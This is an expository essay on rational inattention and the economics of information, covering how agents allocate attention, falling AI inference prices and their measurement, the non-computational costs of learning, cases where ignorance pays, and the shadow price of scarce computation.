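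New options can have similar effects. Armenter, Müller-Itten and Stangebye (2020), in *Rational Inattention via Ignorance Equivalence*, note that options may enter or leave the set an agent considers as more become available. Suppose a farmer can plant a hardy crop that earns 5 in any weather, or a delicate one that earns 6 in a dry year and loses 10 in a wet one. Dry and wet years are equally likely. At λ = 10 she always plants the hardy crop and ignores the forecast. If she could also plant a crop that earns 100 in a wet year and loses 100 in a dry one, the forecast would be worth studying closely. She would then plant the delicate crop when she expected a dry year, and would never plant the hardy crop.

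### Attention that widens in stages

Under other conditions, an agent adds matters to its attention one at a time and never drops any. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, study an agent that wants to know one quantity made up of several attributes. In one of their examples, a governor wants to estimate the total number of cases in a disease outbreak and has a limited number of tests to divide among cities each day.

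The agent starts with the most informative source and adds others at set times while still using the earlier ones. It ends with a constant mix in which each attribute's share of attention is proportional to its weight in the total. The plan depends only on the agent's initial beliefs and the weights, so it stays the same whatever the agent learns along the way, whenever it stops, and whichever decision it has to make.

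Suppose the quantity is the sum of two independent attributes, one with variance 6 and the other with variance 1. One unit of attention adds 1 to the precision of the agent's beliefs about an attribute. The agent studies only the more uncertain attribute until it has spent 5/6 of a unit, which brings that variance down to 1. From then on it divides its attention equally. If the attributes have a covariance of 2, it starts dividing its attention only after it has spent 2.5 units, because what it learns about one attribute also reduces its uncertainty about the other.

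This result requires that the agent's beliefs follow bell curves, that the quantity is a weighted sum of the attributes, and that the cost of an observation does not depend on what the agent already knows. It also restricts how the attributes are correlated. With two attributes, their covariances with the quantity of interest must add up to zero or more. This always holds if the attributes have equal weights or are positively correlated. With more than two, Liang and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which is enough:

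- No two attributes are negatively correlated once one controls for all the others. Learning from one source then makes other sources less valuable.
- No two attributes are positively correlated, but none is negatively correlated with the quantity of interest. Learning from one source then makes the others more valuable.
- The links between attributes are weak compared with the agent's uncertainty about each one. (Formally, in the inverse of the covariance matrix, each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row.)

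An example that violates the two-attribute condition shows why it is needed. Suppose the attributes have variances of 1 and 9 and a covariance of −2.5, and the quantity is five times the less uncertain attribute plus the other. An agent with only 0.05 units of attention should devote it all to the more uncertain attribute, which is a useful indirect guide to the heavily weighted one. An agent with a full unit should devote it all to the heavily weighted attribute, so having more attention leads it to ignore an attribute it would otherwise have attended to.

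Liang and colleagues compare this to consumer theory, in which people buy less of some goods as their income rises. Their conditions guarantee that no source of information behaves like those goods. Even if the conditions don't hold at first, an agent that keeps learning about every attribute will eventually satisfy the third condition and settle into the constant mix.

Their agent also differs from the specialized investor in having fixed stakes. Testing many people in a city does not increase the governor's stake in it, whereas the investor buys more of the assets she studies. Whether a larger budget broadens or narrows attention depends largely on whether the agent can use its knowledge to raise its own stakes.

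### What happened when financial data became cheap

Stock markets provide a long record of attention during a period when processing data became much cheaper. In *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022) study nonfinancial US companies from 1962 to 2016, starting with price informativeness, or how well share prices predict profits.

To calculate it for each type of company in each decade, they test how well a company's market value predicts its earnings three years later, with both measured relative to its assets. They control for past earnings and industry and remove movements common to the whole market. They then multiply the estimated effect of market value by market value's standard deviation.

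Price informativeness can change even if investors know no more than before. For instance, prices respond more to a given piece of news about earnings if investors expect those earnings to grow. Farboodi and colleagues therefore use a model of trading to split price informativeness into volatility, growth and data factors, which multiply together. The data factor is the share of the initial uncertainty about a company's own earnings that the average investor has removed, from 0 (no knowledge) to 1 (complete knowledge).

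| Data factor by decade | Large, high growth | Small, high growth | Large, low growth | Small, low growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1970s | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1980s | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1990s | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2000s | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 2010s | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Investors came to know much more about companies that are both large and high-growth, while their knowledge of other companies stagnated by comparison. Large companies are the 500 with the highest market value, and high-growth companies are those whose market value is high relative to their accounting value. Size alone did not attract attention, since investors knew as little about large, low-growth companies in the 2010s as in the 1960s.

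The individual estimates are rough. The one for small, high-growth companies falls from 0.84 to 0.08 within a decade, and Farboodi and colleagues capped the estimates at 0.95 after their method produced an impossible value above 1. But the differences in trend between the groups are statistically significant. Price informativeness also understates the change in data. For large, high-growth companies, it rose only from 0.015 to 0.023 between the 1960s and the 2010s because a fall in their growth factor, from about 26 to 7, offset much of the gain.

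An average can also hide this kind of divergence. In an earlier version of the work, *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2017) found that the stock prices of S&P 500 companies had become better at predicting earnings mostly because the index had come to contain older and larger companies. For the average public company, prices had become less informative.

Farboodi and colleagues attribute the divergence to the value of data. Investors can take larger positions in larger companies, so information about them is worth more, and growth amplifies this effect. As the largest companies grew relative to the rest, data about them gained the most value. The figures show that an increase in total capacity can go mostly to a few subjects, but they do not isolate the effect of cheaper processing because, on their account, the stakes changed at the same time.

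The attention of a whole market also may not reflect the attention of one agent. In a technical appendix by Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2008), initially identical investors choose to study different assets because an asset that others have not researched is cheaper to buy. The market as a whole can then cover many companies even though every investor specializes.

Veldkamp (2005) observes in *Information Markets and the Comovement of Asset Prices* that information is expensive to produce the first time, so sellers charge less for information that many people want. Investors then tend to buy the same information because it is cheap, even if each would have chosen something else at equal prices. The way sellers price information may therefore concentrate investors' attention on a few companies. This pricing would not affect an agent that does its own research.

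Cheaper data can make prices less informative when investors compete. In a model that Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault published in 2018, investors can trade at once on a rough signal or wait for a more accurate one that takes time to process. When rough signals become cheaper, prices reflect them sooner, which leaves less profit for those who wait. Fewer investors then pay for the accurate signals, and prices may end up further from an asset's true value. This effect would not discourage an agent with no rivals from looking more closely, because the value of what it learns does not depend on who else already knows it.

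## What has become cheaper and what has not

The examples so far have treated λ as a single number and assumed that it falls a hundredfold. Nobody publishes such a number for AI systems, but researchers can track the price of inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer. Developers post these prices per million tokens, and several groups have used them to estimate how fast AI is getting cheaper. Their estimates range from about 18% a year for the most expensive models to a factor of 900 a year for reaching a given score on one benchmark, largely because the groups hold different things fixed.

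### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated how quickly the price of matching well-known models' scores fell on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). GPT-4, for example, answered 33% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, when OpenAI released it in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4 answered 53% correctly at $0.12. The price of matching GPT-4's score fell by an estimated factor of 40 per year. For other scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 per year, and the fastest falls were so recent that it was unclear whether they would last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025.

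A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per answer if it generates more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on a mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimate is a factor of 4.7 a year, but it comes from 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because record-setting models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

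*The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, gives a newer estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the report found that prices have fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. The estimate also accounts for the number of tokens that models use, and it covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article about the report, repeats an example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004, about 725 times less.

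The cost of reaching a benchmark score falls fastest just after the best models first reach it. Pplware reports that, averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score and 32% a quarter two years later. In yearly terms, the decline slows from a factor of about 75 to a factor of about 5. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. Cheaper inference therefore helps most with questions that AI could hardly answer before, and much less with those it could already answer cheaply.

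### The price across the market

All of these figures apply to a buyer who keeps switching to the best deal. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead measures prices across the whole market for text and code. It first combines 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale, then estimates what a given level of capability cost in each month.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The central estimate ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how the analysis handles measurement error and whether it excludes six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Half of the fall came in two months, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

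Meanwhile, the price of any particular model fell by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the decline in the price of a given level of capability came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, so a user who stays with one model gets almost none of the benefit. An agent whose thinking seems to get cheaper over time is really a succession of different models.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. Three versions of that index differ even in direction, and all of their intervals include zero. The main problem is that the number of tokens each model needs comes from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to use for every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result on this point. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold fall, so they do not contradict it.

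Du (2026) uses 62 posted prices from 2020 to 2026 in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorting models into tiers largely by price and not holding quality fixed. Token prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier, every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years among flagship models. These trends fit the data poorly, explaining 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation respectively. The tiers also limit how far prices within them can fall, because a flagship model that becomes cheap enough is no longer classed as a flagship.

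| Measure | What stays fixed | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | Benchmark score | April 2023–March 2025 | Falls 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of running a benchmark | Benchmark score | April 2024–November 2025 | Falls 5 to 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of running the record holder | Nothing, as the record keeps rising | April 2024–November 2025 | Rises 3 to 18 times |
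| Epoch AI, cost of a given performance | Benchmark score | Since 2023 | Falls 13 times |
| Zhu, price per token | Estimated capability | January 2025–July 2026 | Falls about 40% |
| Zhu, price per completed task | Estimated capability | April 2025–July 2026 | No clear change |
| Du, price per token | Market tier | 2020–2026 | Falls about 47%, 36% and 18%, from economy to flagship |

Measures that count the tokens used are more useful for most purposes, because what matters to an agent is the cost of an answer rather than the cost of a token. They suggest that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score has recently fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 each year.

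### Why none of these prices is λ

λ is a price per unit of information, whereas a token is only a unit of text. A model can write a thousand tokens about an applicant without changing anyone's view of him, and a single word from the right source might settle the question.

The cost of reaching a fixed score is closer to λ, but it is a total cost, whereas λ is a marginal one. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes each agent by a curve of the score it reaches at each level of spending. The price series track only one point on that curve. An agent deciding whether to keep thinking needs to know the curve's slope at its current level of spending.

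Suppose an old model answers a firm's questions with 80% accuracy for $1 each, or 90% accuracy for $2 each. A new model offers 80% accuracy for $0.01 or 90% for $1.01. The price of 80% accuracy has fallen by 99%, but going from 80% to 90% still costs an extra $1 per question. If that improvement is worth only 50 cents per question to the firm, it will choose 80% accuracy with either model, so the new model saves it a lot of money but doesn't reduce its error rate.

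Posted prices also include profit, so competition can lower them even when the cost of providing computation stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall about threefold each year from better algorithms and about 1.4-fold from better hardware, with competition lowering them further. Du notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and concludes that the high price of reasoning reflected market power. That conclusion assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs. An agent that buys inference at the posted price benefits equally whether profit or cost falls, but a developer running its own models is affected only by the real cost and by what else it could do with the same hardware.

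Benchmark questions are unusually cheap to investigate. Each one comes with the facts needed to answer it, and somebody has already paid to establish the right answer. Computing is therefore almost the only cost of answering them, but most of what an agent might want to know has other costs too.

### The other costs of finding out

A farmer wants to know whether a new fertilizer would improve her harvest. She can read and analyze existing research, which is mostly computing. She can also collect data by sampling her soil, or run an experiment by treating a few strips of a field and waiting for the harvest. If the treated strips do better, she may want to repeat the experiment the next year in case the result was luck.

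Cheaper AI would lower the cost of the reading and analysis and might help her plan the experiment, but it would not make the crop grow faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research in general will probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts, and that this will create strong incentives to speed up the physical parts.

Waiting differs from the other costs because more money often cannot reduce it. Its size depends on what the agent loses by acting late. If the farmer must order fertilizer in spring, an answer that arrives in autumn is no use for this year's crop, however little she paid for it.

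The cost of checking an answer depends on the kind of answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests, so these checks become cheaper as computing does. Checking a claim about soil requires more soil samples. In such cases, AI may make it much cheaper to propose answers without making it any cheaper to find out which are right.

Suppose every bit of information requires computing and other inputs in fixed proportions. If computing makes up a share c of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, the new cost is

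(1 − c) + c/k

of the old one. When computing is 90% of the cost and becomes 100 times cheaper, the new cost is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the old one, so the total falls about 9.2 times. When computing is 50% of the cost, the total falls only about 2 times. Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Computing's share of the cost | Total falls if computing is 10 times cheaper | If 100 times cheaper | If free |
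|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

The employer who pays $4,000 per bit of information spends it on reading and interviewing. If reading is 90% of the cost and software makes it 100 times cheaper, a bit costs her $436. She will then investigate even an applicant who is 99% likely to be good, which is worthwhile only when a bit costs less than about $1,500. If reading is only half of the cost, a bit costs her $2,020. She will then investigate an applicant who is 90% likely to be good, but will still hire the 99% applicant without investigation.

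In the world of a million matters whose importance falls as 1/i², a hundredfold fall in λ moved the threshold from the 10th matter to the 100th and cut the agent's loss from 0.195 to 0.020. The gains are smaller if only computing becomes 100 times cheaper. If computing was 90% of λ, the threshold moves to the 30th matter and the loss falls to about 0.065. If computing was half of λ, the threshold moves to the 14th matter and the loss falls to about 0.14.

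A second hundredfold fall in the price of computing lowers the total cost by even less. In the 90% case, computing is only about 8% of the cost remaining after the first fall, so the second cannot reduce the total by more than that.

Other prices can fall too. DNA sequencing, a way of collecting data, became 1.84 times cheaper each year between 2001 and 2025, according to figures Pplware takes from Emberson and Roodman's report. That is very fast by ordinary standards but far slower than the 13-fold yearly fall the report gives for AI. Suppose answering a question requires spending equal amounts on sequencing and AI analysis, and both prices keep falling at those rates. After one year, the total cost is 3.2 times lower. After two years, sequencing makes up 98% of the remaining cost, so the total then falls at almost exactly the pace of sequencing.

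### A separate price for each channel

These calculations assume that an agent must combine its inputs in fixed proportions. In practice it can often learn the same thing in more than one way, and then it matters which way has become cheaper. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, give each channel of information its own price. Their example is a used car, whose price is easier to find out than its condition. The agent maximizes the average of

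U − λ₁ I(y₁; o₁) − … − λ_M I(y_M; o_M) − λ_a I(a; y₁, …, y_M)

where U is the payoff, o₁ is what the first channel has to show, y₁ is what the agent takes in from it, and a is the action. As before, I is mutual information. The last term is the cost of turning everything the agent has taken in into a decision.

Cheaper computing lowers λ_a and the cost of any channel that consists of reading or analysis. It lowers the cost of a channel much less if a mechanic has to look under the car. The agent therefore has no single λ, and it may know the price of every similar car in the country but ignore a car's condition.

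The kind of information an agent neglects can matter more than how much it neglects overall. Mu and colleagues simulated a manager who sets wages for several workers over time. When the simulation penalized the manager for attending to the workers' output, the wage gap between more and less able workers narrowed. When it penalized the manager for attending to their effort, the workers put in more effort for essentially no extra pay. The simulation used software agents in a simplified workplace, but it shows that making information easier to attend to can have very different effects depending on the kind of information.

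Cheap computing can also replace a more expensive way of learning. Suppose an agent expects to lose 1 by ignoring some matter and can learn about it only through experiments. Given the price of experiments, it runs them until its expected loss falls to a threshold of 0.2. Now suppose it can first analyze a large set of old records for free, which removes 90% of the variance in its beliefs and leaves an expected loss of 0.1. The agent then runs no experiments, although it is better informed than before.

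The opposite can happen too. A shop with years of security footage that nobody has time to watch has no reason to install more cameras. If software can watch the footage, more cameras may be worth buying.

When experiments cost much more than computation, a more capable model can save more money than cheaper computation does, because it reduces the number of experiments needed. Suppose a laboratory pays $1 for each compound a model suggests and $500 to test it. If one suggestion in 20 works, each success costs $10,020 on average. Making suggestions 100 times cheaper would save less than $20 per success. A model whose suggestions work half the time would reduce the average cost to $1,002, even at the original $1 per suggestion.

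### Good's theorem

If all of these prices fell to zero, looking at more evidence would never lower an ideal agent's expected payoff. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for free evidence and an agent that maximizes expected payoff and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, provided that looking at the evidence has no effect except to inform the agent.

The proof is short. Without the evidence, the agent picks the one action that is best on average. With it, the agent can pick a different action for each thing it might observe. It could still choose the same action every time, so it cannot expect to do worse. If e is the evidence and a the action,

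max over a of E[U(a)] ≤ E[max over a of E[U(a) | e]]

The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the agent observes.

Suppose the employer has a free test that is right 70% of the time, and she uses it on the evenly balanced applicant, who could earn or cost her $10,000. If she hires him only when he passes, she gains $2,000 on average. She should therefore use the test even though it will mislead her in three cases out of ten. Such a test is still worthless for the applicant who is 90% likely to be good, but it does no harm.

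Good's theorem covers evidence but not thinking, because his ideal agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Real agents haven't, and they can also misread evidence or give it too much weight. An agent that expects to make such mistakes may be better off without some information, even when it is free. Greater capability should weaken this reason for ignorance. Other reasons come from the agent's situation or from what it wants, and neither free computing nor perfect reasoning would remove them.

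### When ignorance pays at any price

Good's theorem assumes that the rest of the world stays the same when an agent gathers information. But other people may behave differently once they realize what the agent knows.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth $10,000 to the buyer and $8,000 to the seller. A faulty one is worth $2,000 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth $6,000 on average to the buyer and $4,000 to the seller. They can agree on a price of $5,000, and each gains $1,000 on average.

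Now suppose a free diagnostic shows the seller whether the car is sound, and the buyer knows that she has seen the result. She will not sell a sound car for less than $8,000, and he will not pay that much for a car that may be faulty. She can therefore sell only a faulty car, for perhaps $1,000, so her expected gain drops to $500.

If the seller could run the diagnostic in secret, the buyer would still offer $5,000, she would accept only if the car was faulty, and her expected gain would rise to $2,500. If the diagnostic costs more than $1,500, the buyer can be confident that she has not run it, because it would cost her more than she could gain, but if it is free, he has to assume that she has. Cheaper information therefore leaves her worse off, unless she can prove the result to him. A sound car would then sell for about $9,000 and a faulty one for about $1,000, which brings her expected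 gain back to $1,000.

Free information can also prevent an agreement that depends on nobody knowing who will benefit. Suppose one of two farmers will have a harvest worth $100,000 and the other will have none. Each needs $40,000 to keep the farm. If they agree in advance to share, both keep their farms. If a free forecast reveals who will have the harvest before they agree, that farmer has no reason to share and the other loses the farm. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1971. The farmers can avoid it if they are able to sign a binding agreement before the forecast arrives.

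Ignorance can make a promise easier to keep when binding agreements are impossible. A factory owner who pays $10 a part may promise never to cut the rate, so that workers have a reason to find faster methods. If she can see how long each part takes, she will be tempted to cut the rate as soon as they speed up, and workers who expect this will keep their methods to themselves. They can trust her more easily if she cannot measure their time. Free monitoring could therefore leave her with less output than before, even if she analyzes the data perfectly.

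Some goals include not knowing something. A reader may not want to know how a novel ends, and many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. Someone who values other people's privacy won't read their letters. The knowledge itself would leave the agent worse off by its own goals, so it may refuse information that would improve its other decisions. Making the information easier to get doesn't change this unless the information is useful enough to outweigh the harm of knowing it.

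## Why cheaper computation can remain scarce

An agent may leave a matter unmodeled even though studying it would cost almost no money, because the same computation would do more good elsewhere. Suppose a weather service owns a supercomputer that runs day and night. An extra hour spent on fog at a small airfield adds almost nothing to the bills, but it takes an hour away from the storm forecast. The shadow price of computation is the value of its best alternative use, whatever its money price, so the shadow price of that hour is the accuracy the storm forecast loses.

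An agent that can buy as much computation as it likes keeps buying until another unit is worth only what it costs. When the agent's budget is fixed or the seller rations computation, another unit can be worth more to the agent than its posted price. For example, a programmer who has used up her quota for the afternoon cannot get another answer at the posted price, however low it is.

### Equal value at every margin

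Omohundro's resource balance principle, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is that an agent should divide its limited resources so that an extra unit would add the same amount to expected utility in every part of the system. If one part would gain more from a unit than another would lose, the agent should move the unit to the first part.

Omohundro applies this principle to how a system allocates computation, storage for memories, and effort on mathematical theorems. His running example is a robot whose goal is to win chess games. By this principle, the robot should delete a stored opening if something more useful could take its place, and leave a theorem unproved if the same effort would improve its play more in some other way. Marginal values are equal only across uses that receive some of the resource, because a use receives none if even its first unit would be worth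 less than the shadow price.

Suppose an agent has 100 identical tasks, and using c units of computation on a task yields v × ln(1 + c). One more unit adds about v/(1 + c), so each unit adds less than the one before, and the agent does best by dividing its computation equally among the tasks. The table shows what happens when it gets ten times as much computation.

| Computation | Tasks | Units per task | Shadow price | Total value |
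|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 100 | 10 | v/11 | 240v |
| 10,000 units | 100 | 100 | v/101 | 462v |
| 10,000 units | 1,000 | 10 | v/11 | 2,398v |

Suppose the agent also faces a minor matter that yields only (v/50) × ln(1 + c). The first unit spent on it is worth about v/50, which is less than v/11, so the agent with 1,000 units ignores it. With 10,000 units and the same 100 tasks, the agent spends about one unit on it. If the number of tasks also grows tenfold, the agent is ten times better off in total but still ignores the minor matter, because a unit spent on the other tasks is again worth about v/11.

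### Cheap reading and scarce checking

Simon's remark about the poverty of attention comes from a 1971 chapter on designing organizations. Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015) reproduces the passage, in which Simon explains that information consumes its recipients' attention, so more information increases the need to "allocate that attention efficiently" among competing sources.

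Software can now do much of the reading, but checking what it finds may still be slow. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models an agent that screens K records cheaply and can verify only B of them. A share p of the records are informative, and J is the number of bits that screening a record provides about whether it is informative. The agent can expect the records it verifies to include at most about

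pB + 0.59 √(JKB)

informative ones. Suppose one record in 100 is informative, the agent can verify 100 a day, and screening is very weak, at 0.0001 bits per record. If it screens 10,000 records a day, it finds up to about 6.9 informative ones, compared with 1 if it verified records at random. If it screens 40,000, it finds up to about 12.8.

The formula also gives the shadow price of verification, which is the value of being able to verify one more record. At the upper limit, this rises from about 0.039 informative records to 0.069 when the agent screens four times as many records. Cheaper screening therefore helps the agent but also makes each additional verification more valuable. The size of the effect depends on how clearly the best records stand out. You shows that if the screening scores follow a bell curve, screening more records helps much less. The model takes the number of verifications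 as fixed, which suits laboratory experiments better than computer programs that another program can test.

### Computation per answer and in total

Whether AI today resembles the second row of the table or the third depends on whether extra computation goes into the same tasks or into new ones. Achieving the same result now takes less computation per answer. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an Epoch AI comparison on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens at high effort and got about 27% right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched that score at low effort with 5 million tokens.

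Meanwhile, the average prompt on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, has grown roughly fourfold, according to Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*. *The State of AI*, a report on OpenRouter data by the investment firm a16z, adds that sessions have more turns, as models plan, call other software and revise their work. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the average request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, while coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input.

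Longer prompts suggest that models take more into account on each task, such as a whole program instead of a single function. This is only rough evidence, because a long prompt can contain a lot of irrelevant text.

Total use has grown much faster than the length of prompts. In May 2026, Epoch AI put Google's traffic at 1.2 billion tokens per second and cited an estimate of about 5 billion for all providers. Both had grown about tenfold in a year. Traffic from other software that connects to Google's models has grown more slowly. In October 2026, Alphabet said this traffic was nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* puts this at more than four times the level a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts the increase over the latest three months at 40%, which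 is nearly the same yearly pace.

If prompts had grown fourfold while total use grew tenfold, the number of requests would also have grown. But these figures cover different users and periods, and an agent may make hundreds of requests for a single task. Token totals also don't show how many agents run in parallel or what they work on. Ten agents looking for the same software bug put more computation into one task, which lowers the shadow price in the example, while ten agents looking for ten different bugs may leave it unchanged.

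### Limits on chips, memory and power

Shortages are more direct evidence of a high shadow price. To gauge how close the world is to a shortage, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens Nvidia's latest chips could have produced at the end of 2025. These chips provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and generate 1,000 tokens per request.

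| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips together |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the chips' output about 40-fold. The chips have to fetch a stored record of the whole input from memory for each new token, and the computation needed to process an input grows faster than its length. Considering more information in one answer therefore uses capacity that could have produced about 40 answers to shorter questions.

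Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens software engineers might want. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI every day used it as heavily as people at these companies, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could produce that many with short inputs but could fall short with the longest ones.

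Computing capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while token use is growing roughly tenfold. If the agent with 1,000 units had 3.4 times the computation and ten times the tasks, each task would get 3.4 units instead of 10. The shadow price would rise from v/11 to v/4.4, and the agent would stop attending to some matters it once found worthwhile.

The real gap is probably smaller. Epoch AI points out that smaller and more efficient models made possible much of the growth in token use, that prices have changed, and that nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens. Supply growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, installed capacity could not keep growing 3.4-fold a year for long.

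Memory is a particular constraint. By May 2026, it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* reports that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson also expects shortages of power and construction workers to delay data centers, though this is one blogger's judgment.

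Companies are spending heavily to catch up with demand. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that its customers were still asking for more. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting capacity to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027.

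Sellers benefit from claiming that demand is high, so their actions are better evidence of demand than their statements. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced users' quotas at peak hours. According to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, OpenAI's finance chief has said that the company passes up some opportunities because it lacks computing power. A company in this position ignores things because of the shadow price of computation, even if computation costs it less than ever.

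Epoch AI calculates that the chips in its estimate, running a model as large as Kimi K2.6, could process all the tokens then used worldwide if requests were short or of medium length. Computation therefore looks scarce mainly for agents that run large models on long inputs, which are also the agents best placed to model more of their surroundings.

### The rebound argument

In 1865 the economist William Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) recounts. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, so people used engines for more work. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. If it exceeds 100%, total use rises, which economists call backfire.

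Rebounds are often smaller than that. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every industry becomes 5% more energy-efficient. Energy use still falls by 3.5% in the short run, a rebound of 30%, and by 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 50%. A similar exercise for Spain gave a long-run rebound of 87%.

Whether more efficient AI raises or lowers total computation depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed for an answer, and the price halves too. Total computation then rises only if the elasticity is above one. If it is 1.5, people ask for 2.8 times as many answers and total computation rises by 41%. If it is 0.5, they ask for 1.4 times as many and total computation falls by 29%.

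In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11 from OpenRouter data. They compared companies that sell access to the same open model at different prices. A user who moves to a cheaper company adds to its sales without using any more AI, so the elasticity of the whole market must be lower. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that Jevons's result holds in the short run, but they think it may hold over several years because firms take time to find uses for AI. Their estimates are also uncertain because OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper companies.

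Estimates for rented computing in general vary more widely. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, but newer studies mostly give values between 0.5 and 0.95. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports 1.42 for AI, but this figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models has no natural limit, because more computation keeps improving their answers. But demand can be unlimited without being very elastic. In the example with v × ln(1 + c), more computation always helps. At a price of q per unit, the agent buys v/q − 1 units for each task and spends v − q. When the price falls from v/11 to v/101, it buys ten times as much, but its spending per task rises only from 0.91v to 0.99v. Its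 total spending can grow severalfold only if it has new tasks or more valuable ones.

New tasks do not always appear when computation gets cheaper. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) considers organizations that use AI to evaluate work, and treats a rebound in demand for evaluations as a hypothesis. A rebound requires that many evaluations were worth doing but too expensive, and that other costs, such as human review, do not dominate. It could also be partial, with routine evaluations becoming plentiful while high-stakes ones remain scarce.

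Even a full rebound can reduce ignorance. The shadow price is the same in the third row of the table as in the first, but in the third row the agent works on 900 more tasks and knows as much about each of them as about the original 100. Someone who needs one of the new tasks done gets a much better answer than if the agent had never taken it on.

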